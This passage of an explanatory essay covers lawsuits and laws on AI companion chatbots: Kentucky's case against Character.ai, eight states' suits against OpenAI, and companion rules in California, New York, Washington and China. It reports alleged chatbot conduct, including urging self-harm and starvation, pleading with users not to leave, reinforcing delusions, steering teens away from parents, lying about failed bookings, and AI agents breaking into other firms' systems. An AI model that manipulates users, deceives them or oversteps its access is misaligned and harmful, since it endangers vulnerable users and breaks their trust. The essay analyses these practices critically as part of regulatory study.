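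The unfairness claim is more relevant to engagement design. Kentucky alleges that the company used characters that simulate friendship, empathy and trust to attract and keep underage users, including children under 13, who then disclosed personal and emotional details. The company allegedly used those disclosures to train its model and sell subscriptions. Kentucky says the characters put "engagement over child wellbeing", but the January complaint focuses much more on harmful content and weak age checks than on how the company chose its characters' replies.

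On 7 October the attorney general filed an unredacted version. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that it describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, and encouraged another user who was thinking of self-harm. It is unclear how these chats came about, and the state doesn't give every user's age, though it alleges that some were children. If the transcripts are accurate, they are strong evidence that the product is dangerous but poor evidence that it was optimised for engagement, because insulting users and telling them to go away is unlikely to keep them. Kentucky could therefore win without the court deciding whether tuning a companion for engagement is manipulation.

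Character.ai told the Kentucky Lantern in January that users' safety was its highest priority and that it had gone beyond what the law requires by removing open-ended chat for under-18s in the United States (*Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth*, 2026). Kentucky argues in its complaint that children can get round this by giving a false birth date. The company did not immediately respond to Horwitz about the new passages. Google, which licensed Character.ai's technology and rehired its founders, said it had no part in developing the products. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October, but the chatbots didn't repeat it (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026).

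The allegations remain unproven, and the company's bankruptcy has complicated the case. In the United States, bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but states can still enforce consumer protection law. However, they can't collect damages or fines outside the bankruptcy process. A coalition of 40 attorneys general says a separate multistate investigation found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The coalition also warns that the company's limits on minors are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

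### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The alleged abuses include reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discourages them from confiding in their parents, friends or the authorities, according to the Associated Press article *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

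These suits show that a general assistant can face the same complaint as a product sold as a friend. Iowa's attorney general accuses ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". The states also argue that agreeableness is a means of gaining trust that the firm later misuses, which fits a warm companion better than most of Kentucky's claims do. But their argument depends mostly on the later misuse, so their case would be much weaker against an agreeable chatbot that gave sound medical advice.

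OpenAI says it has built protections for young people that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The Associated Press notes that all of the allegations may concern events before then, but the states doubt that the current version is safer. Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. The cases are at an early stage and also cover matters unrelated to companionship, such as AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

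A companion maker could settle a lawsuit by agreeing to remove the pleas from its product, without any judge having to define manipulation. The Associated Press reports that Meta reached a similar settlement in August, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram.

### Laws written for companions

Legislators have also begun to write rules specifically for AI companions. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both require firms to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The table compares these laws with Washington State's House Bill 2225 of 2026 and a draft regulation that China's internet regulator published in December 2025.

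| Rule | Disclosure that it is AI | Minors | Crisis response | Engagement design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | If a reasonable person could be misled | Break reminders every three hours; limits on sexual content | Yes | No general limit |
| New York | At the start and every three hours | No special rules | Yes | No |
| Washington bill | At the start and at intervals | More frequent reminders; limits on sexual content | Yes | Yes, for minors |
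| Chinese draft | Yes | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Yes | Yes |

An early version of California's bill on AI companions would have required firms to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill. The law lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but a firm can comply fully and still choose every reply to keep users coming back.

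New York's reminders may seldom interrupt anyone. Character.ai's active users averaged about two hours a day, so a typical user would see the notice at the start and stop before the three-hour reminder. The notice may also disclose the wrong fact, because it identifies the companion as an AI but doesn't reveal the firm's aims. Krook also cites an experiment in which some people still thought a chatbot was human after seeing a label to the contrary, and other evidence that labels can deepen trust.

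The Washington bill goes further by requiring firms to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. One of its examples is simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when a young user wants to leave, which is almost exactly the plea. The Chinese draft applied to adults as well. It barred firms from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence, and from obstructing users who want to leave. A companion would have to stop when the user asked to end the session, which would rule out both the hook and the plea. The ban on design goals would be harder to enforce, because a firm can say it was aiming for subscriptions and dependence was a side effect.

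In 2025, the European Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design. Such a law could cover engagement tuning that does too little harm for the AI Act to prohibit.

### A right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein argues in the 2025 book *Manipulation* that everyone has a moral right not to be manipulated, but is more cautious about making it a legal right, because a general ban would be vague and too broad. Courts would have to decide, for example, whether it covered flattering salesmen or tearful films. Sunstein would therefore start by banning particular practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real consent.

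For companions, this would mean banning specific tactics, such as pleas after a goodbye, rather than "manipulative companions" in general. A firm can understand such a rule, and an inspector can test it by saying goodnight 200 times, much as De Freitas's team did. But optimisation may produce an equally effective tactic that isn't on the list, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about failed bookings. A list of forbidden messages also wouldn't cover the warm companion.

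Free speech law is a serious obstacle to restricting what AI companions say in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, and held that games are protected speech even though they are interactive. A rule that no character may beg a user to stay would restrict what people can write, including a novelist's jealous vampire character. Companies can also argue that their users have a right to receive such stories. In 2025 a federal judge in the case over Sewell Setzer's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.ai's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

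Kentucky tries to avoid the problem by challenging how the company designed and marketed the product. It similarly argues that Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, does not apply because the chatbot's words are the company's own. This argument is strong for a companion such as Replika, whose maker controls the character, but weaker when a user wrote the character's description and asked for a possessive lover.

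Legislators could reduce the risk to free speech by regulating something other than what companions say. They could require an exit button that works at once, a setting that lets adults opt in to pleas to stay, or disclosure of the goals firms use to select replies. A ban on using retention to select replies would be more ambitious, and firms would probably defend their selection as editorial judgement. The ban would also be too broad, since it would stop a firm from keeping a better memory or a funnier character because people came back for it.

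### What legal tests add

Because these laws address effects, they allow action against a companion even when nobody at the firm intended its influence. Investigators can also obtain evidence that users and researchers can't. Kentucky told the court that it had drawn partly on confidential documents from Character Technologies. Confidential test results and internal messages could show whether a firm knew why a reply worked.

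The legal tests don't cover many of the wrongs that the philosophical accounts describe. Someone kept awake for ten minutes by a trick has a fair complaint but probably no legal case. A user whom Luna manipulates for the user's own good is in the same position, because she would struggle to show any harm. The difference between the warm companion and the comparison companion also matters little in law. If both send the same messages and do the same harm, a test based on effects treats them alike. Their makers' aims would matter mainly in deciding whether a technique was "purposefully" manipulative under the AI Act, or whether a violation in Kentucky was wilful and so deserved a penalty.
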